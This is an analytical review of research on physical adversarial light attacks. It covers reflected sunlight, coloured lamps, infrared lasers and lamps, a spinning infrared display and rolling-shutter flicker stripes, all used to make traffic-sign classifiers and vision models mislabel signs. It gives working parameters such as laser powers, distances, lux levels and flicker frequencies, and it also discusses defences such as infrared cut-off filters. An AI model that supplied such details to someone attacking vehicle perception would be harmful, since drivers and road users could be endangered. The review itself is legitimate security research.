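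The mirror also needs a clear path to both the Sun and the sign, and it must be angled to reflect sunlight onto the sign. The Sun's direction changes by up to a quarter of a degree a minute, and the beam from a fixed mirror turns by the same amount. Ten metres from the mirror, the reflected shape can drift by more than 4 centimetres a minute. Its edges also blur with distance, as a shadow's do. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) rate RFLA's patterns as more varied than those of lasers and shadows, but no more lasting.

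### Painting over a picture is different from lighting it

The mirror formula shows a problem with the digital results. Wang and colleagues' software mixes the chosen colour $c$ into the original pixel $x$:

$$x_{adv} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,c$$

The software blends colors as translucent paint does, so it can make a surface darker, which added light can't do. For white lettering with readings of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a pure blue shape, (0, 0, 1), at an opacity of 0.7, the software gives (0.27, 0.27, 0.97), a deep blue. If a mirror instead reflects light through a blue sheet onto the same lettering in full sun, with the ratios from the table but blue in place of red, the result is (0.93, 0.93, 1), which is almost white.

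White is the only colour that never darkens a pixel in this formula. When Wang and colleagues allowed only white triangles, the average success rate was 95.13%, so the attack does not depend on darkening. However, a translucent white shape hides detail that reflected light would preserve. At an opacity of 0.7, black lettering with a reading of 0.05 on a background of 0.5 becomes 0.715 on 0.85, and the letters nearly vanish. A mirror with a ratio of 1.72 gives 0.086 on 0.86, so the background is still ten times as bright as the letters. The digital success rates above 97% are therefore results for translucent coloured shapes, only some of which a mirror can produce.

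*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (Hu and Shi, 2022) tested 27 colours of simulated light on ResNet50. ("Catoptric" means reflected by a mirror.) Magenta fooled the network most often, on 96.6% of images, and black least often, on 73.9%. Real black light would be no light and would change nothing, so the simulated black succeeded only by darkening the picture. Hu and Shi recognised that nobody can produce black light and restricted the colours in their physical test.

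### Reflected light without the Sun

Hu and Shi's method otherwise resembles RFLA, though it came out a year earlier. A polygon, a colour and an intensity describe the light, and a genetic algorithm searches for the best combination. The digital test used 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet50 had labelled correctly. These are the results for triangles:

| Intensity | Random triangles | Genetic algorithm |
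|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 22.6% |
| 0.3 | 45.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.6 | 79.9% | 87.9% |
| 0.9 | 92.8% | 96.8% |

The light's intensity affected the attack's success much more than the genetic algorithm did. Raising the intensity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the success rate of random triangles by 67 percentage points, while the genetic algorithm added at most 12 points at any intensity in the table. Hu and Shi chose 0.6 for their physical tests, but they don't say how many lux that represents.

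They describe placing a reflector well away from the target, which should look less suspicious than a card held close to a sign. However, they used coloured lamps as the light source and present the attack as a night-time counterpart to shadows, so their results don't measure how well reflected sunlight works. All 30 indoor samples fooled ResNet50, as did 83.5% of the 103 outdoor samples, which matches 86 successes.

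As in Wang and colleagues' test, the photographs that fooled one classifier were far more likely than the digital images to fool another. All the photographs that fooled ResNet50 also fooled VGG19, compared with 55.85% of the digital images. Hu and Shi give no results for the same street signs without the added light, so poor visibility at night may account for some of these errors.

### A simulator that learns from real light

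*Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, by Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, takes more care over the simulation. They point out that changing only a picture's lightness, as Zhong and colleagues did for shadows, cannot reproduce two effects of added light: red paint changes in saturation, and black paint shows reflections. They trained a neural network $G$ to predict these changes from pairs of pictures with and without the light:

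$$x_{sim} = x + G(x, M)$$

where $M$ marks the lit area. Because the network sees the original picture, it can change black and red paint by different amounts.

The researchers trained the digital version on pictures they had brightened by hand, so its realism depends on their judgement. For the physical tests, they filmed each real sign for 20 seconds under moving light and adjusted the network to match. This makes the simulation more accurate, but an attacker would have to shine light on the sign before the attack.

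The light is a plain circle, with only a centre and a radius to choose. Hsiao and colleagues searched with gradient estimates, and started again elsewhere whenever the estimated slope was nearly zero. They sorted the test pictures by brightness into day and night, left out those in between, and attacked two classifiers per dataset. With 120 queries, they achieved these success rates:

| Classifier | Day | Night |
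|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, first | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, second | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| LISA, first | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| LISA, second | 73.0% | 98.8% |

The daytime rates are well below those of RFLA, which had a far larger query budget and more freedom over colour and shape. Extra queries helped only a little, and at 400 queries the daytime rates ranged from 71.9% to 86.5%. The first GTSRB classifier mislabelled 8.5% of its daytime pictures before the attack.

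With so few queries, a simpler shape can work better. In a separate comparison on 100 pictures per dataset, circles fooled the classifiers on 81.3% of GTSRB pictures and 63.2% of LISA pictures, compared with 68.8% and 29.5% for triangles. Wang and colleagues found that more corners helped, but their search had enough queries to explore the extra possibilities.

Hsiao and colleagues physically tested the attack on four working traffic signs on their campus, using a round mirror by day and a flashlight by night. It fooled the classifier on all four signs in both conditions. The effect was stronger at night, with the classifier's confidence in one wrong label at 99%, compared with 62% by day. Real signs outdoors are a better test than printed pictures, but four is a very small sample. A method that worked on 60% of signs would still fool the classifier on all four about one time in eight.

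Hsiao and colleagues also warn that a similar patch of light could occur by accident, for example when a building's windows reflect the Sun. Sunlight does cause errors without an attacker. *GLARE* (2022) collected 2,157 dashcam images of US traffic signs in sun glare, a condition missing from the LISA and GTSRB datasets. Sign detectors averaged 19.4 out of 100 on a common accuracy score, and 42.3 after training on glare images. But glare usually reaches the camera directly from the Sun, so these scores do not measure how often an accidental reflection on a sign would cause an error.

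### Later work: headlights and laser scanners

A flat mirror must point in exactly the right direction, but retroreflective material, which makes road signs shine in headlights, sends light back towards its source from a wide range of angles. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, stuck patches of it on signs. The patches match the sign's colours by day and shine in an approaching car's headlights at night. The attack succeeded at least 93.4% of the time in simulation at 35 metres, and at least 60% of the time against the sign recognition in two 2024 production cars, a Toyota and a Nissan.

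This solves the aiming problem, but unlike with the mirror, the attacker has to touch the sign and the attack works only in the dark. Tsuruoka and colleagues also asked people to rate how unnatural the signs looked on a five-point scale. The patched signs scored 2.04, close to the 1.81 for ordinary signs, while earlier sticker attacks scored at least 3.69.

Most other recent mirror attacks target LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The mirror redirects the sensor's own beam, so these attacks need no sunlight. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) analyses how mirrors can deceive autonomous vehicles' LiDAR. *MirrorGuard* (2026) addresses a roadside mirror that makes a car detect an obstacle that isn't there, and *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses a moving mirror to make a vehicle misjudge its own position. Wang and colleagues suggested combining several kinds of sensor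 to protect against reflected light, but these attacks show that mirrors can mislead LiDAR too.

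## How do neon beams mislead a classifier?

Coloured lamps can change a sign's appearance after sunset, when a mirror has no sunlight to reflect. Hu and colleagues named their version of this attack Adversarial Neon Beam (AdvNB), after the coloured light that falls on traffic signs in busy cities. Their lamps are pointers that each project a round spot of one colour onto the target.

### A search that adds one spot at a time

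Seven numbers describe a spot: two for its centre, one each for its radius and intensity, and three for its colour. Twenty spots therefore take 140 numbers, compared with six for a triangular shadow. The search chooses the spots one by one:

1. The software adds a spot with random settings to the photograph and asks the classifier for its confidence in the true label.
2. It tries a fixed number of such spots and keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence.
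3. It leaves that spot in place and searches for the next one in the same way.
4. It stops when the classifier chooses a wrong label or the picture holds the maximum number of spots.

Like Duan and colleagues' laser search, this one is greedy, and it never moves a spot it has already placed. Suppose the confidence in "stop sign" starts at 0.95. The best first spot might lower it to 0.80, and the best second spot to 0.55. A different pair might have lowered it to 0.30, but the search cannot find that pair if neither of its spots is the best one on its own.

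Real lamps never match the simulation exactly. The final version of the paper (2023) uses expectation over transformation to account for this. The first version (2022) used a simpler check, accepting a group of spots only if they still fooled the classifier after small changes in radius, intensity and colour. For the physical tests, a mask also kept the spots on the object.

### How much coloured light does it take?

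In the digital test, 20 spots fooled ResNet50 on 84.4% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an average of 189.7 queries. The first version reported 99.3% with about three queries per photograph. Its example pictures each contain 100 randomly placed spots, which add so much colour that an attacker hardly needs to search.

The first version also varied one setting at a time, starting from 40 spots with a radius of 20 pixels and an intensity of 0.3:

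| Setting varied | Lowest value | Starting value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of spots | 5: 42.9% | 40: 82.1% | 90: 93.9% |
| Radius in pixels | 2: 21.8% | 20: 82.4% | 36: 94.6% |
| Intensity | 0.1: 31.6% | 0.3: 81.8% | 0.6: 99.2% |

The three starting values describe the same attack, and their success rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so these digital results are repeatable. They also show how much light the attack needs. On a 500 × 375 pixel photograph, the combined area of 40 such spots is 27% of the picture. Hu and colleagues write that people can hardly see very weak spots, but at an intensity of 0.1 the attack failed on more than two thirds of the photographs.

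The physical tests used at most four lamps, so the 84.4% success rate for 20 simulated spots is a poor guide to what the lamps can do. Five simulated spots fooled ResNet50 on only 42.9% of photographs, although the real spots were larger and often brighter than those simulated ones.

### Four lamps and a stop sign

Indoors, all 36 samples fooled ResNet50. The paper's first version names the objects as an acoustic guitar and a jersey. Outdoors, the researchers lit a stop sign and succeeded on 81.82% of 132 samples. The outdoor attack succeeded every time with the camera straight ahead or 30 degrees to the side, but only 33.3% of the time at 45 degrees.

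These figures do not quite agree. The percentages for other networks fit 45, 43 and 44 photographs at the three angles, or 132 in total. With those counts, the success rates just given would produce an overall rate of about 78%, not 81.82%.

Hu and colleagues do not explain the drop at 45 degrees. A flat sign looks 71% as wide at that angle, which narrows the spots and the lettering. Road signs are also usually retroreflective, so a camera well to one side of the lamps may record much weaker spots.

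The first version of the paper also shows how often the outdoor photographs fooled other networks. It gives a slightly lower rate for ResNet50 at 45 degrees than the final version does:

| Camera angle | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| 30° | 100% | 100% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 45° | 25% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.5% |

Photographs taken from straight ahead fooled all four networks most of the time. Those taken at 30 degrees reliably fooled only ResNet50 and ResNet101, a deeper network of the same design. An attacker who doesn't know the target network could therefore rely on the spots only over a narrow range of angles.

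Hu and colleagues found some backgrounds against which the lamps did not fool the classifier. In some of their pictures, spots beside the object also led to a wrong label. ResNet50 was evidently responding to more than the sign, so a success rate measured at one site may not hold at another.

### Does AdvNB beat the laser beam?

Hu and colleagues present AdvNB as an improvement on Duan and colleagues' laser beam attack. In the digital test, AdvNB needed fewer queries (189.7 instead of 834) but succeeded less often (84.4% instead of 95.1%). Indoors, both attacks succeeded every time.

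AdvNB leads only in the outdoor test, with 81.82% against 77.43% for the laser attack. The two groups ran separate experiments with different equipment. If the laser figure comes from 226 photographs, the smallest number that could produce 77.43%, two equally good attacks would differ by at least this much about one time in three. Photographs of a single sign are also not independent trials, which makes the gap even less informative.

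The choice of angles matters more than this gap. AdvNB's outdoor rate would have been 100% without the photographs from 45 degrees, and lower with more of them. Duan and colleagues give no results for the laser beam at 30 or 45 degrees, so it is unclear which attack is less affected by a change of viewpoint. The ten laser spots in *Adversarial Laser Spot* succeeded 41.67% of the time at 45 degrees, slightly more often than the neon spots.

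A fair comparison would run each attack on the same classifiers and pictures. Irshad and colleagues did this digitally for three older light attacks, but not for AdvNB, using eight networks and two sets of traffic-sign pictures. Average success rates on the two sets were 70% and 60% for the laser beam, 81% and 73% for shadows, and 87% and 85% for simulated reflected light.

### Why the lamps need dim surroundings and pale paint

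A coloured lamp has the same difficulty with daylight as a projector. Suppose a lamp puts 30 lumens of white light into a spot 30 centimetres across, which adds 424 lux, and a perfect blue filter then removes the red and green. The spot changes only the blue reading, by the usual contrast ratio. The last column shows the effect on a blue pixel value of 100 in a typical camera with fixed exposure:

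| Ambient light | Ratio for blue | Blue value of 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lux (sign in dipped headlights) | 22 | 255, the maximum |
| 120 lux (dusk) | 4.5 | 198 |
| 500 lux (office) | 1.85 | 132 |
| 18,000 lux (sunshine) | 1.02 | 101 |

The paint also matters, as it does for a projector. On a stop sign, blue and green spots show up mainly on the white lettering and border. A red lamp turns the letters pink, so they stand out less from the surrounding red paint.

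The first version of the AdvNB paper equates the lamps' effect outdoors in daytime with simulated intensities of 0.1 to 0.7, but gives no measurement in lux. This conflicts with *Adversarial Laser Spot*, by the same lead author, which claims that earlier light attacks fail in daylight. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* also warns that strong lighting weakens laser and projector attacks. The physics supports the view that daylight weakens light attacks when the spot is large enough to colour much of a sign.

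### Later attacks with coloured light

The attack most similar to AdvNB is in *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022), which has the same lead author. It uses a coloured polygon instead of AdvNB's circles, a particle swarm instead of random search, and a projector instead of lamps. The attack fooled ResNet50 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, all 74 indoor samples and 82.14% of 112 outdoor ones.

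In the physical tests, the polygon covered the whole object, leaving only the colour and intensity of an even tint to choose. The outdoor result therefore mostly measures how poorly ResNet50 classifies objects under coloured lighting. The researchers also compared 27 colours digitally, and a medium grey was the least effective, at 77.8%. As in Hu and Shi's simulation, the 27 probably included black, which a beam of light cannot produce.

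Five attacks on ResNet50 have now produced similar outdoor results on street signs:

| Light | Study | Outdoor success | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laser beam | Duan and colleagues | 77.43% | not reported |
| Ten laser spots, from straight ahead | *Adversarial Laser Spot* | 80.56% | 36 |
| Up to four neon spots | Hu and colleagues | 81.82% | 132 |
| Even coloured tint | *Adversarial Color Projection* | 82.14% | 112 |
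| Coloured reflected light | Hu and Shi | 83.5% | 103 |

The digital success rates of these attacks vary much more. One possible reason is that ResNet50, a general ImageNet classifier, often mislabels a street sign under almost any unusual light. If so, carefully choosing the positions and colours would contribute little. Photographing the same signs under randomly placed lamps, and with no lamps, would test this explanation.

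*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed portrait to deceive a face recognition system. Software searches for the red, green and blue values of a colour filter, and the attacker sets a simple lamp to those values. The search accounts for the changes in camera angle, lamp distance and brightness that occur in real photographs. It needs only the system's final decision, not the confidence scores that AdvNB uses.

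*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. The attack, FLARE, uses one spotlight, defined by its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. Each trial runs a whole robot task, which is much slower than classifying a photograph, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation to estimate from past trials which untested settings were most promising. They scored each setting by how far the robot strayed from its path and whether it failed the task. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe a local patch of light by its shape and colour in their attack on vision-language models.

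### Do people notice the light?

Hu and colleagues argue that AdvNB is stealthy because city lights often fall on traffic signs at night and people have learned to ignore them. They support this with example photographs. The argument applies only where such light is common. Even there, light from a shop sign would normally tint a whole road sign, not put separate round spots on it.

They add that an attacker could work by remote control from 100 metres away and switch the lamps on only briefly. But a lamp that puts 400 lux on a sign from 5 metres would deliver only 1 lux from 100 metres, because its beam would spread over a spot 20 times as wide.

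The papers on reflected light and colour projection use almost the same words as the AdvNB paper to argue that their attacks are stealthy, changing only the name of the light. Both state that "human observers have difficulty distinguishing between natural and artificial" light of the type they use, but neither reports testing this with observers.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), whose lead author later led the laser-beam study, had already tested a similar claim by asking 130 people whether altered pictures looked natural. The paper's attack disguises its changes as a natural style, such as rust or stains. Participants judged 80.7% of the pictures from this attack natural, but only 19.0% of those with an ordinary adversarial patch.

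Irshad and colleagues later included two light attacks in a similar test, though not AdvNB. They showed 32 people ten groups of traffic-sign pictures in random order, without naming the method behind each picture. The participants rated realism from 1 to 5:

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Simulated wear and tear (Irshad and colleagues' own attack) | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
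| Shadow | 1.66 |

Shadows came last in the ratings, although Zhong and colleagues had proposed them as a more natural alternative to lasers. The test was limited because people studied still pictures for as long as they liked, whereas a driver sees a sign for a few seconds, and because a simulated triangle may look less convincing than a real shadow. Over half of the participants also had a background in computer vision. Even so, the ratings show that an effect doesn't necessarily look natural just because something like it occurs in nature.

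In the video study in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, however, most people failed to report stripes of sunlight on the road. The stripes were uncoloured and resembled ordinary lane markings, so the result is weak evidence that people would miss red, green, blue and yellow spots on a stop sign.

Someone who notices the spots may also find the attacker. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) argues that people can easily trace visible beams to their source. The lamp has to shine in plain view of the target for as long as the attack is working.

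## Can infrared or flickering light avoid the limits of visible light?

Researchers have found two ways to light a sign so that a camera records a pattern while people see nothing unusual. One uses near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. The other uses visible light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Both work only on certain cameras, and the added light must still be bright enough to show up in daylight.

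### Why cameras record infrared

People can't see light with a wavelength above about 760 to 780 nanometres, but the silicon in a camera sensor responds up to about 1,000. Each pixel measures only how much light reaches it, so the camera relies on red, green and blue filters over the pixels to record colour. These filters let some infrared through, which makes an infrared spot appear in the picture in a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

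Most cameras have an infrared cut-off filter that blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Some vehicle cameras lack one, because infrared improves the picture at night. *Invisible Reflections* names the Tesla Model 3 as an example, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* adds systems from Mobileye and Mercedes. Manufacturers rarely publish whether their cameras have the filter.

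Lumens and lux measure how bright light looks to people, so infrared adds almost nothing to either. In one daytime test from *Invisible Reflections*, a 226-milliwatt laser at 780 nanometres lit a 31-centimetre spot on a stop sign. By a rough calculation, this added about 0.03 lux to ambient light of 982 lux, far too little for anyone to notice.

Lux is based on the sensitivity of the human eye. A camera sensor responds quite differently, so the usual ratio in lux does not predict how strongly the infrared spot will show. Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared, which an unfiltered camera also records, whereas white LED lamps emit almost none. An infrared attack that works indoors under 1,000 lux of LED light may therefore fail under 1,000 lux of daylight.

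### An infrared laser spot

In *WIP*, a 2023 workshop paper, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues shone an infrared laser through lenses to put a 15-centimetre spot on a sign three metres away. They simulated the spot at different positions and searched for the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence. In a room with 100 lux of ambient light, the real spot fooled the classifiers in all 40 photographs of a stop sign and all 40 of a speed limit sign.

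They also aimed the laser at random positions, a control that many studies of visible light lack. Random positions succeeded in only 6.75% of stop sign photographs and 34% of speed limit sign photographs, so the choice of position mattered. But each set of 40 photographs had ten frames against each of four backgrounds, which is closer to four independent trials than to 40.

*Invisible Reflections*, from the same group, searched over the spot's diameter and the laser's power as well as the spot's position. Laser light scattered by a rough surface produces a grainy pattern called speckle, which is difficult to simulate. The researchers therefore photographed real spots at several sizes and powers, and used a neural network to estimate how spots would look at the sizes and powers in between.

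The tests used four cameras that had no infrared filter, including two made for vehicles. Indoors, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials for one combination of camera and classifier and in 100% for all the others. With the laser at 26 milliwatts, it worked up to 25 metres from the sign. Beyond that, the beam spread too much and the success rate dropped to zero.

Ambient light still affected the attack. A spot tuned at 100 lux fooled the speed limit classifier at every level from 50 to 300 lux, but its success on the stop sign dropped sharply above 230 lux. The researchers suggest this happens because the purple speckle stands out less against red paint than against white.

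Outdoors at night, in 120 lux, 45 milliwatts of laser power was enough to fool one stop-sign classifier. By day, in 982 lux, fooling another stop-sign classifier took 226 milliwatts, and the researchers had to move the laser from 3 metres to 1.5 metres from the sign. Even 982 lux is low for daytime. If the necessary power rises in proportion to the ambient light, a sunny day with 18,000 lux would require about 4 watts, four times the maximum output of their laser. An invisible beam that strong would also be a serious danger to people's eyes.

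The researchers then filmed the signs from a car approaching from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres an hour. The classifiers mislabelled the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames, by day and by night. Results for the stop sign varied more. At night, a classifier trained on GTSRB mislabelled it in 99% of frames at the lowest speed and 85% at the highest. By day, it did so in 80% to 88% of frames.

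The spot did not always work on other models or at other distances. Spots tuned on a small network always made DenseNet121 and ResNet50 mislabel the speed limit sign, but never the stop sign. One spot made the object detector YOLOv3 miss a stop sign every time from six metres, the distance used for tuning, but never from four, five or seven metres.

### An infrared lamp behind a printed film

One round spot gives an attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes how to make more detailed patterns without a laser, by shining a 12-watt infrared lamp at the sign through a transparent film printed with small dark squares. In the camera's picture, the lit parts of the sign change colour, while the parts shaded by the squares look normal.

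The film has 256 positions for squares, and a greedy search chooses which of them to fill. To simulate the colours, the researchers photographed a sign with and without the lamp in ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux. They then attacked stored pictures at six light levels. These are the success rates for up to 192 squares, as listed in the conference slides for *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*:

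| Ambient light | Any wrong label, GTSRB | Any wrong label, LISA | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit, GTSRB | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit, LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 95.1% | 98.0% | 76.4% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 lux | 94.9% | 97.8% | 73.4% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 93.6% | 96.4% | 69.2% | 97.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.0% | 93.9% | 57.2% | 90.7% |
| 4,000 lux | 67.9% | 81.7% | 15.1% | 59.3% |
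| 5,000 lux | 28.6% | 40.8% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

The attack's effectiveness hardly drops up to 2,000 lux, then falls sharply between 3,000 and 5,000 lux. Even 5,000 lux is less than a third of the light on a sunny day.

The physical tests took place in about 1,000 lux, with the lamp two metres from the sign and the camera usually four metres away. The researchers made ten patterns for each of four goals: to make the classifier read a speed limit as lower, read it as higher, read a stop sign as a speed limit, or misread a sign in any way. All 40 patterns worked indoors and 37 worked outdoors. The classifier read the signs correctly when the lamp shone without a pattern, so the infrared light alone did not cause the errors.

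Most of these tests used a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter. Nine out of ten patterns also worked on a vehicle camera. In videos from a moving car, the attacks on the classifier succeeded in 85% to 99% of frames at 10 kilometres an hour and 84% to 98% at 30. These are strong results for a device that costs less than 50 dollars, but they apply to dimmer light than most signs receive for much of the day.

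### A spinning infrared display

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack with a persistence-of-vision display, a row of lights on blades that spin so fast the lights merge into one picture. Advertising displays that seem to float in the air work the same way. The attack uses infrared LEDs, so people see only a nearly transparent fan, while a camera without an infrared-blocking filter records a bright disc or two bright sectors.

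The LEDs shine directly at the camera, so their light does not have to reflect off the sign. The main display was 30 centimetres across and stood in front of the sign. A smaller, portable version attaches to the sign with magnets, so it is not a contactless attack.

The camera can record the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts for at least one full turn:

$$t_{exp} \ge \frac{1}{f_{rot}}$$

where $t_{exp}$ is the exposure time and $f_{rot}$ is the number of turns per second. The webcam in Lovisotto and colleagues' projector study exposed each frame for 33 milliseconds at 120 lux, which would require about 30 turns a second. At 600 lux it exposed for 9 milliseconds, which would require 111. A camera in bright daylight might expose for only 1 millisecond, and no ordinary motor could spin the blades 1,000 times a second. Kühr and colleagues therefore intend the attack for dawn and night.

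They chose the display's position with a simulation that pasted photographs of the disc onto a picture of the sign and counted the wrong labels at each point. They then filmed a real stop sign and a German 30-kilometre speed limit sign, indoors in daytime conditions and at night under car headlights. They give no lux figures for these tests. The table shows the share of frames that each of two classifiers got wrong when the display showed a full disc:

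| Sign and classifier | Light | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | Day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ResNet-50 | Night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | Day | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | Night | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit, ResNet-50 | Day | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Speed limit, ResNet-50 | Night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
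| Speed limit, ConvNeXt small | Day | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit, ConvNeXt small | Night | 87.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the blades spinning but the LEDs off, both classifiers labelled all of these signs correctly. The two-sector pattern was less reliable at night, making ConvNeXt small mislabel the stop sign in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres. Kühr and colleagues attribute this to an exposure too short to capture a full turn of the blades.

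They ran the daytime footage of the stop sign through ten more models, for a total of 12. At 20 metres, the disc fooled eight of the ten in every frame, although one of those eight also made errors at that distance with the LEDs off. At 5 metres, it never fooled eight of the ten and fooled the other two in less than 10% of frames. A car might therefore recognise the sign when it gets close, but at 50 kilometres an hour it covers the last five metres in about a third of a second.

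The disc's position mattered more for some classifiers than for others. When the researchers deliberately put the disc in a poor position, ResNet-50 mislabelled the stop sign in 1.5% of frames at 5 metres but in all of them at 20 metres. ConvNeXt small mislabelled it in 1.2% of frames at 15 metres and 63% at 20 metres, compared with 100% at both distances when the disc was well placed.

In five drives through an indoor car park at up to 10 kilometres an hour, the 15-centimetre portable display fooled seven classifiers, some far more often than others. ConvNeXt small mislabelled the speed limit sign in 79% to 86% of frames, ResNet-50 in 28% to 64%, and a larger ConvNeXt in 23% to 60%.

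### What an infrared filter prevents

Kühr and colleagues filmed their display with two versions of the same camera, one with an infrared cut-off filter and one without. Both main classifiers mislabelled every frame from the camera without the filter. The filter removed the display from the picture, and both classifiers then labelled every frame correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%.

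The filter works with any classifier because it removes the light before the camera records an image. It should also stop the laser and the lamp if it blocks their wavelengths. *Invisible Reflections* reports successful attacks at 780, 830 and 980 nanometres. A filter that blocks only wavelengths above 800 nanometres would let the 780-nanometre light through.

An infrared filter worsens a camera's vision at night, which is why some manufacturers leave it out. Adding one to cars already on the road would also mean changing their cameras. The filter doesn't stop visible light either. Kühr and colleagues built a second display with coloured LEDs, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame at all four distances. However, people can see those discs, so the attacker loses the main advantage of infrared.

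### How flicker becomes stripes

Flickering light can pass through an infrared-blocking filter because it is visible. People see a steady glow once the flicker exceeds roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second. Most digital cameras, however, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. If the light changes colour during this process, different rows record different colours, producing horizontal stripes.

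Suppose a lamp switches evenly between red and blue, with $F$ full cycles a second, and the camera starts each new row $t_r$ seconds after the one before. The width of a stripe in rows is then

$$w = \frac{1}{2\,F\,t_r}$$

One of the studies below used a vehicle camera that has 1,088 rows and starts a new row every 30 microseconds. At 500 cycles a second, each colour lasts 1 millisecond and makes a stripe about 33 rows wide. A 60-centimetre sign 20 metres away covers about 120 rows of the picture, enough for three or four stripes. At 10 metres it covers 240 rows, enough for about seven. To keep the same pattern on the sign, the attacker must halve the frequency as the car halves its distance.

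The flicker rate also determines whether the stripes move between frames. At 30 frames a second, a light flickering 500 times a second completes 16⅔ cycles per frame, so the stripes shift by two thirds of a cycle each time. At 510 times a second, it completes exactly 17 cycles per frame, so the stripes stay in place.

Exposure time determines how sharp the stripes are, because each row records the average light over its whole exposure:

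$$g(v) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{v t_r}^{v t_r + t_e} s(t)\,dt$$

Here $v$ is the row number, $t_e$ is the exposure time and $s(t)$ is the lamp's brightness in one colour at time $t$. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, each row collects light for half a cycle of the flicker, which runs at 500 cycles per second, and the stripes have soft edges but strong colours. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, every row collects one full cycle of red and blue, so the stripes disappear. Slower flicker would give wider stripes, but with an exposure of 1/250 of a second, any change of colour spreads over 133 rows, which is more rows than the sign fills at 20 metres.

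### From a coffee mug to a moving car

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to use this effect to make adversarial examples. They lit objects with flickering LEDs and photographed them with a phone. They had the classifier's weights, so they computed the flicker pattern with gradients. Since an attacker cannot know when the camera will start a frame, they used expectation over transformation to find a pattern that works wherever the stripes fall.

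ResNet-101 labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different viewpoints at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750 of a second. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second and weakened as ambient light increased. Sayles and colleagues expected it to be most useful indoors or in low light. The attacker also had a limited choice of wrong labels, since stripes resemble some things more than others. In simulation, the mug was labelled "perfume" 99% of the time, but a rifle was labelled "binoculars" only 35% of the time.

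A sign seen from a moving car is harder to attack because the stripes shift and change in number. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used a roadside sensor to measure the car's distance and adjusted the flicker to match. A second version also detected the start of each frame with a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire, so the attacker needs access to the car beforehand.

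They drove towards a real stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour, in daytime under partly cloudy skies. The car carried a camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving platform, and they planned the attack for an exposure of 1/1000 of a second. These are averages for attacks computed with the classifier's weights, except where the table gives a minimum:

| Light on the sign | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the most common or chosen wrong label |
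|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost none | almost none |
| Sayles and colleagues' method | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Flicker adjusted to the car's distance | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Flicker also timed to the camera | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

As a control, the random stripes show that coloured stripes alone did not confuse this classifier. Synchronisation made the classifier mostly give the label the attackers had chosen, "priority road". Without it, the wrong label keeps changing, and a car's software could treat that as a fault.

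Attacks computed from the classifier's outputs alone did almost as well on the stop sign but worse on a yield sign, whose triangular shape may make it easier to recognise. In a stationary test on the yield sign, the version without camera timing never caused an error, and the timed version produced the chosen label in only 10.1% of frames. Distance also weakened the effect. With the timed version, the classifier misread more than 97% of frames within 25 metres, but 77.6% when the whole sign first came into view. Raising the car's speed to 20 or 30 kilometres an hour made no clear difference.

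### The narrow range of light for flicker

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of exposure time on a one-tenth-scale model road. At exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, the attack worked at all the distances they tried. At 1/500 it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 the classifier never gave the chosen label. Stronger ambient light also made the attack less successful, and they advise against trying it on a sign in direct sunlight.

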